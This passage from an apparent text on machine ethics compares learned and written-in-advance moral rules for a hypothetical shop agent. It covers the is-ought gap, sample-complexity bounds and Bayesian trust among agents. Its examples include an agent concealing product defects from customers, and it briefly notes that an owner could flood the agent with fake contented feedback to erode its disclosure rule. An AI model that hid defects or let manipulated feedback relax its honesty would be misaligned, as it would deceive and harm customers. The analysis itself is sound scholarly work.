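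Feedback gives customers only limited control over the agent's values, because its designers decide how to collect and use that feedback. Tolmeijer and colleagues list three problems in drawing ethics from the public: whose values to include, how to find out what they are, and how to combine them. The designers of the Casuist agent settled all three when they decided to ask only the buyer, to use a scale from "none" to "very high", and to add up the answers. Customers can answer on that scale, but they have no way to object that the agent should also have asked the friend who lent her coat.

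### Can an agent learn what it ought to do?

For Kim and colleagues, Tay illustrates a mistake that goes beyond bad data. From the fact that people behave in a certain way, it does not follow that they ought to. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap. An agent that copied human sellers would in effect reason like this:

1. Most sellers keep quiet about missing properties.
2. Therefore, it is acceptable to keep quiet about them.

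The conclusion does not follow without a further premise, such as that agents ought to do what most sellers do. That premise would need its own justification, which watching more sellers would not provide.

Copying better people does not solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues cite research on "bounded ethicality", in which people unconsciously act against their own moral beliefs, for example by favouring their own group or overlooking misconduct that benefits them. Professional ethicists are about as vulnerable to such influences as anyone else. Choosing good examples therefore requires a principle for telling them from bad ones, and learning that principle from the examples would be circular.

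An agent that learns from measured welfare reasons differently:

1. Concealing the defect caused less well-being than telling the truth would have.
2. An act is wrong if another available act would have caused more well-being.
3. Therefore, concealing the defect was wrong.

This argument is valid, and the objection does not change that. Experience helps to establish the first premise, and the designers wrote the second. Kim and colleagues accept that bottom-up learning does not automatically make the mistake, particularly if ethical principles are used to validate what the machine learns. But the objection does show that feedback can never support the second premise. Anyone who builds such an agent has to defend utilitarianism by argument, just as someone who writes a rule against deception has to defend the rule.

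The published Casuist agent avoids the is-ought gap by assuming that an act is "full unethical" if it scores below 0.2. This premise is less defensible and, as it stands, arbitrary, because no ethical theory implies it.

Local opinion can also affect the agent through people's feelings. In a town where every seller hides defects, a customer who gets soaked might blame the weather. He reports the usual average pleasure for an average time, but his displeasure is "low" and lasts a "very low" time. The sale scores 0.36 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.28, compared with 0.04 where customers expect honesty and feel cheated. On the corrected scale, 0.28 becomes 0.64, and the concealment counts as "ethical". A hedonist can accept this because the customer does suffer less. Others will think a bad custom has still determined the agent's moral verdict, even though the agent measured only pleasure and displeasure.

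Delphi is closer to the agent that copies people, since it learned from their moral judgements. Zhong and colleagues report that Talat and colleagues criticised it for treating a description of what people think as guidance on what to do. A defender could reply that people's judgements are evidence of what is right, even though they do not make it right. The strength of that reply depends on how reliable the judgements are. They may be reliable enough for ordinary shopkeeping. Tolmeijer and colleagues think that ordinary people and experts largely agree about conduct in many everyday settings, and that difficult dilemmas are rare there. The reply is much weaker where a whole society may be wrong, as with slavery.

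The evidence about bias also counts against people who write rules. Kim and colleagues would answer that a principle can have a justification that anyone can examine, whatever the faults of its author. This is an advantage over a pattern in data, but it does not settle which principles to use, and they say that they do not attempt a full defence of the ones they chose.

### What a learning guarantee requires

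Shaw and colleagues ask whether anyone could prove that an agent will learn to act morally. They answer that it is possible under certain conditions. They treat moral behaviour as a function that assigns an action to every situation. The agent receives examples of the right action and looks for a function that fits them. A standard result from the theory of machine learning then gives the number of examples it needs:

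m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| − ln δ)

Here m is the number of examples, |H| is the number of candidate functions, ε is the largest acceptable error rate, and δ is the chance that the learned function will exceed it.

Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe every sale in the shop, which makes 1,024 kinds of sale, and the agent has to learn when to disclose a defect. The designers will accept errors in 5 per cent of sales and want to be 99 per cent sure of doing no worse. If any pattern of right answers is possible, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ candidate rules, and the formula requires 14,288 examples. That is about 14 times the number of kinds of sale, so it would be easier to write down the right answer for each kind.

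If the designers know that the right policy is a single combination of features, such as "disclose if the property is missing and the customer will be outdoors", 312 examples are enough. Each of the ten features must be present, must be absent, or does not matter, which leaves 3¹⁰, or 59,049, candidate policies.

The saving comes entirely from what the designers already knew. Shaw and colleagues explain this with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible functions. The designers therefore have to know roughly what form the right answers take, and the candidate functions must include the true one. If the agent should disclose a missing property whenever the customer has asked for it *or* will need it, no single combination of features expresses the policy, and the guarantee no longer holds.

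The argument also assumes that someone has chosen an ethical theory and restricted the setting in which the agent works. The examples have to show morally optimal behaviour, so somebody must already know the right answer in all 312 sales. The agent must also be able to get unlimited examples, drawn evenly from the whole range of situations. The Casuist agent meets almost none of these conditions. It learns from its own sales, including the bad ones, and serves whichever customers walk in. If hikers are rare, it will have few examples of the sales in which mistakes matter most.

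A consequentialist would also object that the formula counts errors without weighing the harm each one does. An agent could fail every customer bound for the mountains and still stay within its 5 per cent limit. An agent that gave needless warnings in 20 per cent of sales would break the limit but do far less harm.

Shaw and colleagues concede that finding a suitable set of candidates and enough examples may be harder than writing out the moral decisions by hand, the work that learning was supposed to avoid. They respond by lowering the standard, arguing that a machine should only have to behave as well as people do, and they excuse its conduct until it has had time to learn. People make this allowance for children, but they also supervise them and do not usually give them positions of responsibility.

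Their alternative is a group of agents that learn from one another. Each agent moves its principles towards those of the others and gives more weight to agents it trusts. If they communicate often enough, they will converge. It is less clear that they will converge on anything good. Take a town where most sellers conceal defects. An agent there believes that a moral seller discloses a defect in 10 per cent of sales and an immoral one in 50 per cent, and it thinks a certain seller equally likely to be either. It then sees her disclose a defect. By Bayes' rule, which Shaw and colleagues use to model trust, the probability that she is moral becomes

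(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17

The honest seller loses influence because she is honest. Shaw and colleagues also require an agent's principles to be consistent, few in number and applicable to everyone. The rule "never mention a defect" could still meet these requirements, because it is simple and consistent, and every seller in the town could follow it.

They would be less troubled by this than their critics, because they hold that morals emerge from societies and have meaning only within a group. Someone who thinks slavery was wrong even where nearly everyone accepted it will not think convergence is enough. The argument is also still a proposal, and their next steps include building a system to see whether the agents converge.

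A learning guarantee resembles the proofs for rule-based agents. Model checking can show that an agent follows its rules, and the formula can show that a learning agent will probably follow the pattern in its examples. In both cases, people still have to make sure that the rules or the examples are right.

### What each half of a hybrid would supply

Kim and colleagues conclude from the is-ought gap that a machine needs both approaches, with ethical principles supplying all the moral standards and learning only establishing facts. In their design, an agent's plan has the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A". Each principle yields a "test proposition", a factual claim that must be true for the plan to be ethical. For the plan to conceal a defect, a utilitarian principle might yield the claim that concealment produces at least as much well-being as telling the truth. A principle of generalisation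 might yield the claim that sellers would still profit from silence if all of them kept silent. The agent can use feedback, returned goods and weather records to check such claims.

They are wary of looser hybrids, in which designers impose a few rules and the machine learns everything else by observation. If the machine learns ethical norms this way, the gap returns. For example, a shop agent might have a fixed ban on lying but learn from human assistants when to volunteer information. It would be copying the assistants' views about honesty, including their faults.

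Some existing hybrids do learn norms. MedEthEx, an adviser for healthcare workers by Anderson, Anderson and Armen, starts with written duties such as avoiding harm and respecting a patient's choices. It then learns which duties outweigh others from training cases for which an ethicist has given the right answer. By Kim and colleagues' standard, this method draws moral conclusions from expert opinion. That may still be reasonable in medicine, where Zhong and colleagues note that people agree more about particular dilemmas than in most fields. They recommend hybrids for practical reasons, because rules are easier to explain and learning handles new situations better, but in sensitive matters they would use data only as a supplement or last resort. They compare this to a child who learns basic values from her parents before she has much experience of her own.

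For the shop agent, the written half would have to specify whose welfare counts and require the agent to compare each act with its alternatives. It should also limit acts whose harm later feedback cannot undo, such as selling a climber an unsafe rope. The learned half would supply facts about customers that the designers could not list in advance.

The disclosure rule could combine learned ethics with ethics written in advance. It now applies only to properties the customer asks for. The designers could extend it to any property the customer probably needs and let the agent learn what that covers. Suppose the designers set the threshold at 10 per cent, and 22 of 40 customers who mentioned the mountains and bought a jacket that was not waterproof came back to complain. The agent would then warn anyone who mentions the mountains. It could learn about sailing and fishing in the same way, without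 a separate exception for each. The designers would still supply the judgement that it is wrong to hide something a customer needs.

This version still lets 22 people get wet. The agent could avoid most of that by mentioning every missing property it knows of at first, then learning which ones it can leave out. If a customer hears that a jacket is not waterproof and puts it back, the agent learns much the same as it would from a customer who got soaked, with little harm to the customer. The early sales would be tedious, and the shop would lose some of them. The Casuist agent cannot learn this way because it starts with only a desire for income.

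If feedback can relax the agent's rules, a dishonest owner could send in contented customers until the agent stopped mentioning defects. Arkin's design for autonomous weapons prevents this with a component that, as Tolmeijer and colleagues describe it, can only make the constraints stricter. By contrast, Ramanayake and Nallur's robot for elderly care can temporarily break a written rule when the circumstances justify it, using cases and expert knowledge, according to Zhong and colleagues.

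Whether learned ethics or ethics written in advance is better probably depends on how much harm a mistaken exception could do. The shop could safely let its agent learn to stop telling actors that their costumes are not waterproof, but it should not let the agent learn to stop telling climbers that a rope is unsafe, however many customers are satisfied.
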